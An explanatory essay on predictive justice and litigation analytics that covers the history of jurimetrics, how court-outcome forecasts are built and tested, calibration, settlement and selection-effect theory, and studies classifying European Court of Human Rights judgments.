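# Predictive justice and jurimetrics: what statistics on court decisions can and cannot do, and whom they serve

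## What predictive justice and jurimetrics are

"Predictive justice" is the usual name in continental Europe for estimating court outcomes from statistics on past decisions. "Jurimetrics" is an older and broader term for the quantitative study of law and court decisions. "Litigation analytics" refers to the commercial products that report statistics on courts, judges, lawyers and case outcomes. Lawyers, insurers, company legal departments and litigation funders (investors who pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds) use these statistics to quantify legal risk.

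A typical user is an in-house lawyer at a French company. An employee the company dismissed has sued, and the finance director wants to know how much the claim will probably cost. Several products provide figures for this. *Justice prédictive ou legal analytics ?* (Kirat, 2021) shows that Predictice gives the rate at which courts accepted or rejected such claims and the sums they awarded, broken down by court, year, gross monthly salary and seniority. A competing product from the legal publisher Dalloz lets the lawyer filter judgments by the employee's age, post and length of service, and see what employees received for unfair dismissal in euros and in months of salary.

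Suppose employees in comparable cases won 60 times out of 100, and the winners received €30,000 on average, with half of the awards between €20,000 and €40,000. The lawyer multiplies 0.6 by €30,000 to get €18,000, then adds legal fees. The result is a first figure for the reserve, the money a company or insurer sets aside for the expected cost of a claim. Under a judgment, the company will pay either nothing or something like €30,000, and almost certainly not €18,000, so the range matters as well as the average. The comparable judgments matter too, because the lawyer can read them to check whether they resemble the case at all.

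Such a tool is most useful for estimating the sum a court will award, because of how French courts divide their work. The Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, reviews how lower courts interpret the law but, as Kirat explains, not how they assess amounts. Two courts can therefore award different sums on similar facts, and a lawyer who has read all the doctrine still cannot say which sum to expect. The same tools do poorly on legal argument. Kirat likens them to a *barème*, a scale of awards, and sees no effect on case law in the strict sense.

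### From Holmes to the database

The idea that law is something to forecast is much older than the software. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law*, asked an audience of law students to look at law as a "bad man" would. Such a man cares nothing for ethics but wants to stay out of jail, so he wants to know what the courts are likely to do. Holmes defined law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". He also expected the future of legal study to belong to "the man of statistics and the master of economics", though he used no statistics himself and thought that the policy views behind a ruling often escaped exact measurement.

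Loevinger (1949) coined the word half a century later, in *Jurimetrics*, on the pattern of biometrics and econometrics. He wanted lawyers to replace jurisprudence, which he called "mere speculation about law", with the scientific investigation of legal problems. Forecasting was a small part of his programme, which ranged from lie detection to unstable marriages, but he did ask for statistical measures of how individual judges behave in each category of case. In a footnote, he adds that someone had kept such records in New York for a few years and then stopped because the results disconcerted the judges.

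The first computations dealt with the US Supreme Court. Kort (1957), in *Predicting Supreme Court Decisions Mathematically*, studied cases in which convicted people complained that they had had no lawyer. He used some of these cases to derive a numerical value for each fact the justices had stressed, then used those values to calculate the results of the rest. Twenty-five justices had sat during the quarter century he covered, and he found that the turnover made no decisive difference. Reed Lawlor, another pioneer, treated the judge and the law as constants and the facts of the case as variables. His results were promising, according to De Mulder, van Noortwijk and Combrink-Kuiters (2010) in *Jurimetrics Please!*, but often unclear in the grey area between obvious wins and obvious losses, which is where a client most wants a prediction.

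In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), a unanimous Supreme Court overruled the precedent behind the right-to-counsel cases and gave a lawyer to every defendant who faced a serious charge and could not afford one. The facts that Kort had weighed no longer decided such cases. Baade (1963), in his *Foreword* to a symposium on jurimetrics, argued that if the justices had been impressed by the statistical pattern, they might have adopted it as their test, turning a description of past behaviour into a rule.

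The Association of American Law Schools set up a jurimetrics committee in 1960, and Harris (1967), in *Judicial Decision Making and Computers*, reports a national conference at Yale in 1963. Jury Verdict Research, a firm in Cleveland, sold probability tables by subscription to personal injury lawyers. Nagel (1966), in *Judicial Prediction and Analysis From Empirical Probability Tables*, complained that the firm gave them a mass of percentages without a sound way to combine them. The academic work then faded. De Mulder and colleagues say this was in large part because someone with legal training had to read and code every case by hand, so most projects ended as pilot studies.

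Open court data revived the business. *Predictive justice*, an article from the French business school EDHEC, notes that a French law of October 2016 provides for free public access to court decisions, which legal technology companies need as raw material. In 2020, Trasberg's *The advent of legal analytics* named Lex Machina, Predictice and Premonition among a growing number of commercial projects. Some of their analysis went well beyond win rates, showing, for example, which lawyers tend to succeed before a particular judge and which cases that judge tends to cite.

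### Why many practitioners reject "predictive"

Several French jurists would like to drop the adjective "predictive". The magistrate Emmanuel Poinas prefers "forecast", and the EDHEC article supports his choice because "prediction" in French also suggests oracles and prophecy. This connotation may help sell a product, but it does not make the analysis more useful. Another magistrate, Antoine Garapon, says the algorithms "augment the present" by analysing the past.

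Kirat's objection goes beyond wording to what exactly is being predicted: the court's reasoning, its stated grounds, the operative part of the judgment, or the facts. A table of past awards is a description, and it becomes a forecast only when someone applies it to a case that no court has yet decided. Much published research on "prediction" does something different, because it works on the text of judgments already written. The word "justice" is also a problem. A system that learns from past rulings is meant to anticipate what judges may do, which *AI Approaches to Predictive Justice* (Galli and Sartor, 2023) distinguishes from supplying the correct decision. If the courts of a region have undervalued some kind of injury for twenty years, a good forecast will undervalue it as well.

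Some writers also apply the label to tools that have little to do with lawsuits, such as predictive policing and the scores that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In the narrower sense that matters to the company lawyer, predictive justice means forecasting a court's decisions rather than a person's behavior.

### How to build a forecast

Forecasting starts with collecting decisions, and the choice of decisions limits what can be forecast. Nagel used 137 international disputes to which the United States was a party, all from four law school casebooks. Editors choose casebook decisions for their teaching value, so ordinary disputes rarely appear among them. De Mulder and colleagues recommend a homogeneous set in which every court answered the same question.

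The next step is to code the outcome as the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the father got custody of the child. Real judgments are hard to reduce to a yes or a no. An employee who claims €50,000 and receives €4,000 has technically won, but the person coding the case has to decide whether to count it as a win.

Then someone chooses the features, which are the facts about each case that the model will use. Holmes had already explained that a lawyer leaves out the white hat his client wore when making a contract, because the courts will act the same way regardless. In the custody study that De Mulder and colleagues describe, important features could include the expert's advice and which parent was already looking after the child when the case began. They want at least two people to code each case. A current language model can read a case in seconds, which removes most of the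 labour, but the codes may still be wrong.

Fitting the model means finding out how much each feature should count. Nagel's simplest method needs only index cards. For each category of each feature, he worked out how often the United States had won. Where American domestic law governed, for instance, it had won 85% of 53 cases. To score a dispute, he added up the percentages for its seven features. One of his examples is a suit from 1949, in which a creditor of the German chemical company I. G. Farben went to court in Switzerland to stop the United States and its allies from confiscating the company's Swiss assets. The relevant rates were:

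- 0.25 for cases under another country's domestic law
- 0 for cases in which the United States sought reparation
- 0.33 for foreign courts outside Britain
- 0.61, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.73 for the remaining four features

The sum is 3.27. The United States had won 22% of the 18 disputes with scores between 3.27 and 4.17, and all of the 20 with the highest scores. It lost the Farben case.

It might seem more natural to look for past cases that match the new one on every feature. Nagel did the arithmetic on that. His seven features, with all their categories, allow 163,800 combinations, and he had 137 cases to spread over them. Adding up separate weights is a way around the shortage. The price is an assumption that each feature counts for the same amount whatever the others are. (He also tried a weighted version that allows for overlap between features; at its best cut-off it made exactly as many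 mistakes.)

The last step is the test, where the early work was weak. With the best dividing line between predicted wins and predicted losses, Nagel's scores sorted 105 of the 137 cases correctly, or 77%. But he had used those same 137 cases to pick the features, compute the percentages and draw the line. The Farben score is the exact bottom of his lowest band, so the case was almost certainly in the sample, and its loss had helped produce the low numbers used to "forecast" it. A model tends to look better on the cases used to build it than on new ones. With few cases and many candidate features, some features will also match the results by chance.

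A fair test fits the model on older cases and scores it on later ones, because the model's users need to predict decisions that haven't been made yet. Testing on a random share of cases held back from the same years is better than nothing, but it doesn't show whether the model still works after the law changes. A model of the right-to-counsel cases could have passed such a test in 1962 and been useless in 1963, after *Gideon* changed the law.

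### Accuracy, base rate and calibration

Accuracy is the share of outcomes that a forecaster gets right. It means little unless compared with the base rate, which is the score from always predicting the most common outcome. If a court reverses two cases in three, someone who knows nothing about law can score 67% by always predicting "reverse". A forecast has to beat the base rate to be useful. The United States won 65% of the time in Nagel's sample, so his 77% accuracy amounts to 16 more correct answers out of 137 than he would have had by always predicting a United States win. De Mulder and colleagues warn that the further the base rate is from one half, the harder it is to improve on.

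Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and results. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 75% of the events given a 75% chance happen. Calibration is different from accuracy, which is the share of outcomes predicted correctly. Suppose a court reverses 200 of 300 appeals. A forecaster rates 200 of the 300 as likely reversals, and the court reverses 170 of those and 30 of the other 100. The forecaster has predicted 240 of the 300 outcomes correctly, an accuracy of 80%. The forecasts are also calibrated if they gave each appeal in the first group an 85% chance of reversal and each appeal in the second group a 30% chance.

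| Forecaster | Stated probability of reversal | Accuracy | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the base rate | 67% for every appeal | 67% | yes |
| Separates the cases | 85% for 200 appeals, 30% for 100 | 80% | yes |
| Separates them and overstates | 99% for the same 200, 1% for the same 100 | 80% | no |

The first forecaster's probabilities are perfectly calibrated but don't help tell one appeal from another. The third forecaster is as accurate as the second but much more dangerous to rely on. If a company has won €1 million in the lower court and its case is among the 100 where reversal is unlikely, a 30% chance of reversal means an expected loss of €300,000 on appeal. At 1%, the expected loss is €10,000, and a finance director who believes that figure will set aside far too little. For anyone who uses probabilities to estimate financial losses, calibration is at least as important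 as accuracy, and sellers who advertise a single accuracy figure leave it out.

Checking calibration also takes many cases. The United States won 75% of the 20 disputes in one of Nagel's middle bands. Testing that rate would require new disputes with similar scores. The United States should win about 15 of the next 20, but anything from 12 to 18 wins would be unremarkable even if the true rate were exactly 75%. A tool that narrows its search to one court, one salary band and one length of service is soon left with samples of this size.

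### How lawsuits end, and who wants the forecast

A civil claim can end without a contested judgment. The parties may settle, usually on terms they keep private. The claimant may drop the claim, or the court may dismiss it early because it was filed too late or has some other defect. If the defendant never responds, the court can enter a default judgment for the claimant. Only the remaining claims reach a contested judgment, either after a trial or on written submissions alone.

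This changes what the 60% means for the company lawyer. Suppose that of 100 dismissed employees who sue, 60 settle, 15 drop out or lose on a preliminary point, and 25 go to a contested judgment, which 15 of them win. The win rate among judgments is 60%, but it covers only a quarter of the disputes. The lawyer cannot simply apply it to the rest, because disputes fought to judgment differ from those that settle (the selection effect). The coding of outcomes can also mislead, since a claim listed as withdrawn in the court file may well be one that the employer quietly paid.

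Companies and their advisers are the main users in the EDHEC account, and they want to know whether to sue, seek another way of resolving the dispute, or withdraw. Outside lawyers use the figures to advise clients, and funders use them to choose which claims to finance. Unlike most people who go to court, an insurer is a repeat player, a party with many similar cases, so it can tolerate errors on individual claims if its forecasts are right on average. A 60% chance of winning means something different to a dismissed employee who needs the money and has no other claims to offset a loss.

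All of these users are deciding what to do about a dispute, but adjudication, in which a court decides a case with reasons that bind the parties, stays with the judge. The thesis to test is therefore that predictive justice helps people evaluate risk and does not adjudicate. People have long feared that machines would replace judges. In *Jurimetrics, No!*, a satire in the American Bar Association's journal, Ohio dismisses its circuit judges in 1975 and installs machines, one of which had settled a labour case in under three minutes. Kirat calls the robot judge a myth, but notes a movement towards platforms that resolve some disputes without a hearing.

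The harder cases for the thesis don't involve robots. If both sides and the judge consult the same table of past awards, the average can start to work as a tariff that no legislature has enacted. Judges may also feel pressured to stay close to the figures. The EDHEC article, which favours these tools, warns of a culture of conformity if analytics lead judges to make conventional rulings to get a good rating.

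## What theory says past judgments can reveal

Lawyers mostly consult past judgments to decide whether to settle, and for how much. Economists have a simple model of that decision, which also explains why the judgments in a database can be a misleading sample of all disputes, including those that settle.

### The settlement range

Suppose a dismissed employee claims €100,000, and a trial would cost her and the employer €15,000 each, whoever wins. She puts her chance of winning at 70%, so she expects an average of €70,000 in damages, minus €15,000 in costs, and should turn down any offer below €55,000. The employer puts her chance at 50%. It expects to lose €50,000 in damages and €15,000 in costs, so it should be willing to pay up to €65,000. Both sides would rather settle for any sum between €55,000 and €65,000, called the settlement range, than go to court.

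In general, call the award J, the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance p(P) and p(D), and their trial costs c(P) and c(D). The plaintiff accepts no less than p(P) × J − c(P), and the defendant pays no more than p(D) × J + c(D). The range disappears, and the case goes to trial, when

(p(P) − p(D)) × J > c(P) + c(D)

The left side is the parties' disagreement expressed in money, and the right side is what they would together save by avoiding a trial. At 70% and 50%, the disagreement is worth €20,000 and the saving is €30,000, so they can settle. If the employee believes 80% and the employer 40%, the disagreement is worth €40,000. She wants at least €65,000, the employer will pay at most €55,000, and they go to trial.

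Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, explains that a trial requires a plaintiff who is more confident of winning than the defendant thinks she should be. If both sides put the employee's chance at 90%, they can still settle for between €75,000 and €105,000, and the employer pays more than it would in a weaker case.

The parties can also disagree about the size of the award. In one of Shavell's examples, both sides give the plaintiff a 60% chance of winning, but she expects an award of $200,000 and the defendant expects $100,000. Their estimates of the expected judgment therefore differ by $60,000, which rules out a settlement if a trial would cost the two of them $50,000 in total. A table of past awards could make a settlement possible by bringing their estimates of the award closer, even if it contained no information about who is likely to win.

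The formula assumes that neither side minds risk. A person afraid of ending up with nothing will accept less than the formula gives, which makes settlement more likely. Even when there is a range both sides would accept, they still have to agree on a figure within it, and they may fail if one knows something the other doesn't.

### Which disputes reach a judgment

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, asked which disputes produce disagreements large enough to lead to a trial. They placed every dispute on a line according to its facts. In negligence, a case against a very careful defendant is far to the left, and a case against a very careless one is far to the right. Somewhere on the line is the decision standard, the minimum care that counts as non-negligent. The plaintiff wins if the case is to the right of the standard and loses otherwise. Both sides know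 where the standard is, but each estimates the case's position with some random error, so each can only estimate the probability that the plaintiff will win.

An error of a given size changes the estimated chance of winning much more when a case is near the standard than when it is far from it. Klerman and Lee (2025) illustrate this with numbers in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, a review of four decades of work on the model. Suppose the defendant's reading of the facts is one standard deviation (roughly, one typical error) better for the defence than the plaintiff's. If the plaintiff thinks the case is on the standard, she puts her chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%. If she thinks it is two standard deviations on the losing side, she puts her chance at about 2% and the defendant puts it at about 0.1%. With €100,000 at stake, their estimates of the expected award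 differ by €34,000 in the close case and about €2,000 in the hopeless one. If their joint costs are €30,000, only the close case is worth taking to trial. Cases the plaintiff is almost certain to win settle for the same reason.

Tried cases therefore bunch around the standard. If the parties estimate very accurately, only the closest cases go to trial. About half of these fall on each side of the standard, so plaintiffs win about 50% of trials, whatever the law is and whatever mix of disputes arose. This fifty-percent result also requires both parties to have equal stakes. Doctors sued for malpractice, for example, may lose their reputation as well as the award, so they will pay extra to settle cases they seem likely to lose. The model then predicts that plaintiffs win fewer than half of the trials.

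Priest and Klein then argued that people can learn little about the law or the courts from how often plaintiffs win. If so, the win-rate tables that analytics companies sell would be nearly worthless.

Later work has kept the selection effect but dropped most of the rest of Priest and Klein's theory. Lee and Klerman's *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (2016) gave the first full proofs, showing that the fifty-percent result holds in the limit, as the parties' errors shrink towards zero. In real litigation, those errors are far from zero. Priest and Klein saw that about 1% of American cases went to trial and inferred that the other 99% settled, but judges dispose of many cases on motions. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at about two thirds and say that in other countries it is often 20% or lower. Consistent with this, Waldfogel's *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between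 Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (1995) found that plaintiffs won close to half of trials where trials were rare, say one case in ten, but that their win rate was far from half where trials were common.

Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, made a more basic objection, using a common model of litigation in which one side has information that the other lacks. An example from his 2003 chapters shows how it works. A plaintiff with $100,000 at stake can't tell what kind of defendant she faces. Of all defendants, 10% would certainly lose at trial, 60% would lose half the time and 30% would lose one time in five. A trial costs each side $10,000. Her best single demand is $60,000, which every defendant accepts except the 30% with the strongest cases. Plaintiffs would have won 46% of these disputes if all had gone to trial, but they win only 20% of the actual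 trials. With other proportions, their win rate at trial could be anything. Gelbach (2016) showed that the settlement condition set out above also allows any win rate.

Win rates still carry some information. Klerman and Lee cite a study of employment discrimination suits by Siegelman and Donohue, who expected workers to bring weaker claims in recessions, when new jobs are harder to find. Plaintiffs did win a smaller share of trials in recessions, which would not have happened if selection had removed every difference in the quality of claims.

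Researchers can rarely observe selection directly, because they would need to know how settled cases would have ended at trial. In the best test that Klerman and Lee found, Studdert and Mello had experts review the files of medical malpractice claims, including settled ones. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't, so trials made doctors look more careful than they were. Klerman's own study of private prosecutions in the thirteenth century found selection in the other direction. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had already settled. Juries found 37% of the defendants in settled cases guilty, compared with 82% in unsettled ones, so the unsettled cases alone would make defendants as a group look guiltier than they were. In *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*,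 Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) found that settlements and judgments in New York had almost the same average and a very similar spread, which suggests little or no selection.

Selection can raise a published win rate, lower it or leave it about right, depending on the type of dispute, so there is no standard correction for it.

### What selection does to a forecast

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims for €100,000 each, 700 are strong, with a 90% chance that the plaintiff would win at trial, and 300 are uncertain, with a 50% chance. Almost all of the strong claims settle, but only half of the uncertain ones do.

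| | Strong claims | Uncertain claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Would win at trial | 90% | 50% | 78% |
| Settle | 95% | 50% | 81.5% |
| Reach judgment | 35 | 150 | 185 |
| Expected wins among judgments | 31.5 | 75 | 106.5 |

The published win rate is 106.5 out of 185, or about 58%, although plaintiffs would have won 78% of all the claims. A tool that learns from the 185 judgments and can't tell the two groups apart will predict a 58% chance of winning for every plaintiff. Most plaintiffs have a strong claim and a 90% chance of winning. With trial costs of €15,000, such a plaintiff should refuse anything below €75,000, but the tool's figure would make €43,000 look acceptable. Collecting more judgments doesn't help, because a database of 185,000 that came about in the same way would also show 58%, and would look more authoritative.

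Better features do help. If the tool can use whatever distinguishes strong claims from uncertain ones, such as a written admission by the employer, its estimates will be centred on the right figures, 90% and 50%. But strong claims make up 70% of the claims filed and only 35 of the 185 judgments, so the estimate most users need comes from the smaller sample.

No feature helps if the difference isn't in the record. Shavell gives an extreme case in which 99% of defendants were negligent and 1% were not, and plaintiffs can't tell which is which. Plaintiffs demand close to the full $100,000 from everyone. The negligent defendants pay and the others go to trial with their exonerating evidence, so defendants win every recorded case. Awards can mislead in the same way. Suppose 99% of plaintiffs lost $100,000 and 1% lost $200,000, and defendants, unable to tell them apart, offer $100,000 to all. Only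 the plaintiffs who lost $200,000 go to trial, so every recorded award is $200,000.

For some users, however, 58% is the right number. A lawyer whose settlement talks have just collapsed and a funder that invests only in cases already heading for judgment both have cases that came through the same filter as the 185 judgments. When a claim first arrives, before anyone knows whether it will settle, 78% is the better guide. The French company lawyer whose database showed employees winning 60 times out of 100 likewise needs to know what stage the case has reached and whether the cases in the database got past the same stage. Comparisons between courts are more reliable than the rates themselves, provided that similar disputes reach the two courts and settle at similar rates.

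Researchers can reduce the problem by starting from filed cases instead of judgments. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, treating settlement as a possible outcome alongside winning and losing. They find that settlement is most common among moderately predictable cases. Users can then estimate how likely a case is to settle, but not who would have won the cases that settled.

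### When the law changes or gives no answer

Even a perfect sample describes only how courts decided in the past. A new statute can make past awards a poor guide to future ones, as *Gideon* did with the right-to-counsel cases. If a legislature caps compensation for unfair dismissal at ten months' salary, every earlier award above the cap becomes misleading for cases under the new law, and there are no awards to replace them until courts have decided some of those cases. The effect of a change of judges is harder to date, because the rule stays the same and only its application shifts.

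Selection makes the win rate an unreliable way to detect a change in the legal standard. Suppose the standard moves in favour of plaintiffs and lawyers on both sides know it. Defendants now pay to settle claims they would previously have fought, and the remaining trials are close calls under the new standard. The win rate may barely move, although the price of a settlement has gone up. Lee and Klerman note that in one version of the model, if the parties estimate accurately enough, a change in plaintiffs' favour can even lower the share of trials they win.

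Widespread forecasting could make old patterns last longer. Stevenson and Wagoner (2015), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Big Data*, warn lawyers that some predictions will become self-fulfilling and others self-defeating. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, describes how self-fulfilling predictions could keep doctrine from changing. Courts need some claims that would very probably lose under current doctrine, because those claims give them a chance to revise it, but such claims are also the least likely to reach a judgment. If lawyers stop bringing them because a tool predicts a 3% chance of success, the old pattern continues and the tool still appears accurate.

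An older argument concerns whether every case has a right answer to predict. Legal philosophers distinguish easy cases, in which the rules settle the result, from hard cases, in which they don't. Priest and Klein's line has no hard cases in this sense, because every dispute falls on one side of the standard or the other and the uncertainty comes entirely from the parties' errors. If that were true of real disputes, enough information could in principle push every forecast to 0% or 100%. If some cases have no answer in law, a forecaster has to find regularities elsewhere, perhaps in the judge's habits, and where there are none, 50% may be the best possible forecast.

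It is unclear how common hard cases are. In the literature that Lera and colleagues summarise, writers on legal indeterminacy argue that it is real but moderate, and judges mostly describe few of their own cases as hard. Selection models predict that many of the cases that reach judgment are hard, since the easy ones should have settled. Both could be right, because a case may be easy for a judge who has heard all the evidence even if the parties were uncertain about it a year earlier.

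The win rate can't resolve this either. As Stiglitz points out, plaintiffs who win half the time might have had even chances in every case, or half of them might have been sure to win and the other half sure to lose. Telling these apart requires a probability for each case before the decision. A test of this kind on the US Supreme Court largely supports the view that litigated cases are uncertain.

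### Who would pay for a forecast

Suppose someone solved all these problems and sold a forecast that was always right. Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, works out who would buy it. His model has one seller, and a buyer can show the forecast to the other side, which has no reason to doubt it.

A plaintiff who buys the forecast will show it if she is going to win and keep quiet if she is going to lose. But if the defendant knows that she bought it, he can infer from her silence that she is going to lose. He then stops offering money, and she drops the claim because a trial would only cost her more. Likewise, if the plaintiff knows that the defendant bought the forecast, hiding a bad one reveals as much as showing it. Both sides therefore learn the result even though only one of them pays for the forecast.

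Gans finds that if the two sides already agree on the odds, neither buys the forecast; they settle first and save the fee. But the option of buying it can still change the settlement amount. For example, if both sides give the plaintiff a 60% chance of winning €100,000, and a trial would cost her €25,000 and the defendant €15,000, splitting the settlement range down the middle gives her €55,000. With the forecast, she would get €95,000 if it was favourable and nothing if it wasn't, an average of €57,000. If the forecast costs €1,000, being able to buy it raises her settlement to €56,500, and the seller earns nothing. Gans concludes that a seller would do better to charge a subscription than a fee per case, as legal technology companies already do.

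Disagreement creates real demand, since each side expects the forecast to prove it right. The table below applies the model to the two disputes from the start of this section, with €100,000 at stake and trial costs of €15,000 a side. It gives the most that each party would pay if the other didn't buy. Under the American rule, each side bears its own costs. Under the English rule, the loser pays for both. (The second row corrects a slip in the paper's algebra.)

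| Plaintiff's and defendant's estimates | Cost rule | Without a forecast | Plaintiff would pay | Defendant would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | American | Settle at €60,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| 70% and 50% | English | Settle at €63,000 | €17,500 | €5,500 |
| 80% and 40% | American | Trial | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| 80% and 40% | English | Trial | €18,000 | €6,000 |

When the estimates are 70% and 50%, the parties would have settled anyway. The forecast saves no trial costs, so any gain to one side is a loss to the other, and together they are worse off by the fee. When the estimates are 80% and 40%, the forecast replaces a trial and saves the parties €30,000 between them. Even then, they may not buy the forecast, because if both sides value it about equally, each would prefer the other to pay. Gans does not resolve this problem.

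The English rule makes trials more likely because each side expects the other to pay the costs. If the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 75% and the defendant puts it at 50%, they can settle between €60,000 and €65,000 under the American rule. Under the English rule, she won't accept less than €67,500, and the defendant still won't pay more than €65,000. Shavell notes, however, that the English rule also raises the stakes, which pushes people who dislike risk back towards settling.

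The English rule also shifts demand towards plaintiffs. A plaintiff who learns in time that she would lose saves both sides' costs under this rule, but only her own if each side bears its own costs. Gans concludes that if the parties are heading for trial under either rule, the English rule lowers the price that a seller can charge. His formulas don't support this in general, since in the example the highest price rises from €15,000 to €18,000.

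Much of the model depends on the forecast being perfect and on each side knowing whether the other has bought it. If the defendant can't tell whether the plaintiff has a forecast, her silence means little. But anyone negotiating with an insurer that subscribes to a forecasting service can assume it has checked the forecast. Gans also assumes that neither side has private information, although such information is a large part of why real cases fail to settle.

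*AI and the law* (2024) mentions Gans's model together with one by Casey and Niblett about "robot judges". The two subjects are related because, in Gans's model, a plaintiff who is forecast to lose gets nothing, just as if she had lost in court, but no judge has heard her and nobody has given her reasons.

Theory can establish the direction of these effects but not their size. Recovering the 78% from the 58% would require knowing how often each kind of claim settles and how the settled claims would have ended. Researchers would also have to measure how accurate real forecasts are and whether litigants believe them. Litigants tend to be overconfident. If the employee in the first example keeps her own estimate of 95% while the employer accepts a tool's estimate of 60%, she wants at least €80,000 and the employer will pay at most €75,000, so they still go to trial.

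## Studies that classify judgments already written

Most published accuracy figures for "predicting" court decisions come from the same kind of experiment. Researchers download a court's judgments and extract the section that sets out the facts. They label each case with its result, such as "violation" or "no violation", and train a model to match texts to labels. Then they give the model the facts sections of other judgments and count how often it picks the right label. The selection effect applies here too, but even without it the experiment would not be a forecast, because the court wrote the text after hearing the case.

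### The Strasbourg study of 2016

The best-known example concerns the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues used 584 cases: 250 under Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), 80 under Article 6 (fair trial) and 254 under Article 8 (private and family life). For each article they picked equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so random guessing would score about 50%. They removed the part of each judgment in which the Court announces the result.

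The researchers counted how often each of the 2,000 most frequent phrases of one to four words occurred in each case. They also grouped phrases that tend to appear in the same cases into 30 topics. A support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two classes, gave each phrase or topic a positive or negative weight, and the weighted total decided the label. To test the model, the researchers split the cases into ten parts, trained it on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part.

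Their best combination, the topics plus the subsection on the circumstances of the case, got 79% of the labels right on average: 75% for Article 3, 84% for Article 6 and 78% for Article 8. The topics alone averaged 78%, so knowing roughly what a case was about worked nearly as well. The section on legal argument did worst, at 62%.

Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. The support is weak because, as they point out, many of the cases had no section on legal argument, which would lower that section's score regardless of what judges respond to. Judges also choose which facts to mention with legal rules in mind, so the facts section contains a good deal of law.

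The news article *AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016), published with the study, said the method had predicted the Court's decisions with 79% accuracy. The researchers would have liked to use the parties' applications and briefs but had no access to them, so they used judgments as a "(crude) proxy". They were more careful than the news article, writing that their approach could predict outcomes if the two kinds of text were similar enough, and that this needed more evidence.

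They also warned that few applications reach a judgment. In 2015 the Court gave 891 judgments on the merits and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications. A new applicant's main risk is therefore an early rejection, which a model of judgments can do little to predict.

### Why the facts section gives the result away

When the dismissed employee sues, the French company lawyer from the earlier example has a dismissal letter, some emails and a manager who insists that he gave the employee two oral warnings, which the employee denies. A year and a half later, the court states among the facts in its judgment that the employee had received no warning. This finding is the court's answer to the main question in dispute. A model that uses it to classify the case as "employee wins" could not have helped the lawyer at the start, because the court had not yet made the finding.

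Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, explain how such findings get into the text. Each side refines its account as the case goes on, and witnesses say new things at the hearing. The court has to choose between conflicting accounts, and then writes down only the facts that matter under the legal rules it considers relevant. Medvedeva and McBride quote other researchers, who describe the resulting statements of fact as summaries "written by the decision-makers themselves and tailored for consistency with the decision".

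Aletras and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave three reasons for thinking it less serious in Strasbourg. The Court has limited powers to investigate and mostly takes the facts from national courts. It has to present them in neutral terms. And the parties usually agree on what happened and argue only about whether it violated the Convention. These are decent reasons, and researchers could check them in Strasbourg, but they don't carry over to an employment tribunal or any other court of first instance, where establishing what happened is much of the work.

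### The same cases before and after the decision

When the Strasbourg court thinks an application deserves a reply, it sends the government a summary of the applicant's account with a list of questions. It does this for about 15–20% of applications, often years before deciding them, and publishes the documents, which are called communicated cases. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, matched these documents to the eventual decisions. They could then train and test the same kinds of model on the same cases twice, once with the facts section of the final text and once with the communicated case.

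They measured performance with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of cases labelled "violation" that really were violations. Recall is the share of real violations that the model labelled as violations. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and it gives a low score if either quantity is low. The test for 2019 had 540 cases, of which 311 were violations. Working from the communicated cases, a neural network called H-BERT labelled about 272 as violations and was right about 196 of them. Its precision was 196/272, or 0.72, its recall was 196/311, or 0.63, and its F1 for violations was 0.67. For non-violations it was 0.61. The average of the two, known as macro F1, was 0.64. With the facts sections of the final texts, the same type of model scored 0.92.

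The averaging matters because answering "violation" every time would give an F1 of 0.73 for violations, better than H-BERT's, but zero for non-violations, and so a macro F1 of 0.37. That constant answer would be correct in 58% of cases, while H-BERT's forecasts were correct in 65%, an improvement of only seven percentage points.

People usually cite this study for one year's scores, 0.92 against 0.64, but the other years' scores differ. The table gives macro F1 for H-BERT and for a support vector machine like the one in the 2016 study.

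| Year of decision | H-BERT, final text | H-BERT, communicated case | Support vector machine, final text | Support vector machine, communicated case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The 2019 gap is the largest of the five. For H-BERT, a gap of 0.16 to 0.18 was more usual, which is still most of the difference between a fairly good classifier and a mediocre forecaster. The more advanced model also beat the simple one on the final texts every year from 2016 to 2019, but the two were practically level on the communicated cases. Much of the apparent technical progress was therefore in exploiting text that no litigant has before judgment.

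In 2020 the gap vanished because whatever the classifiers had relied on until 2019 stopped working, and their accuracy fell sharply. Medvedeva and colleagues looked at the length of the texts, their vocabulary, the countries involved and the Court's policies, and found no explanation for the drop. The forecasts weren't much use that year either. The best was 65% accurate, but 67% of the cases were violations, so predicting a violation every time would have been more accurate.

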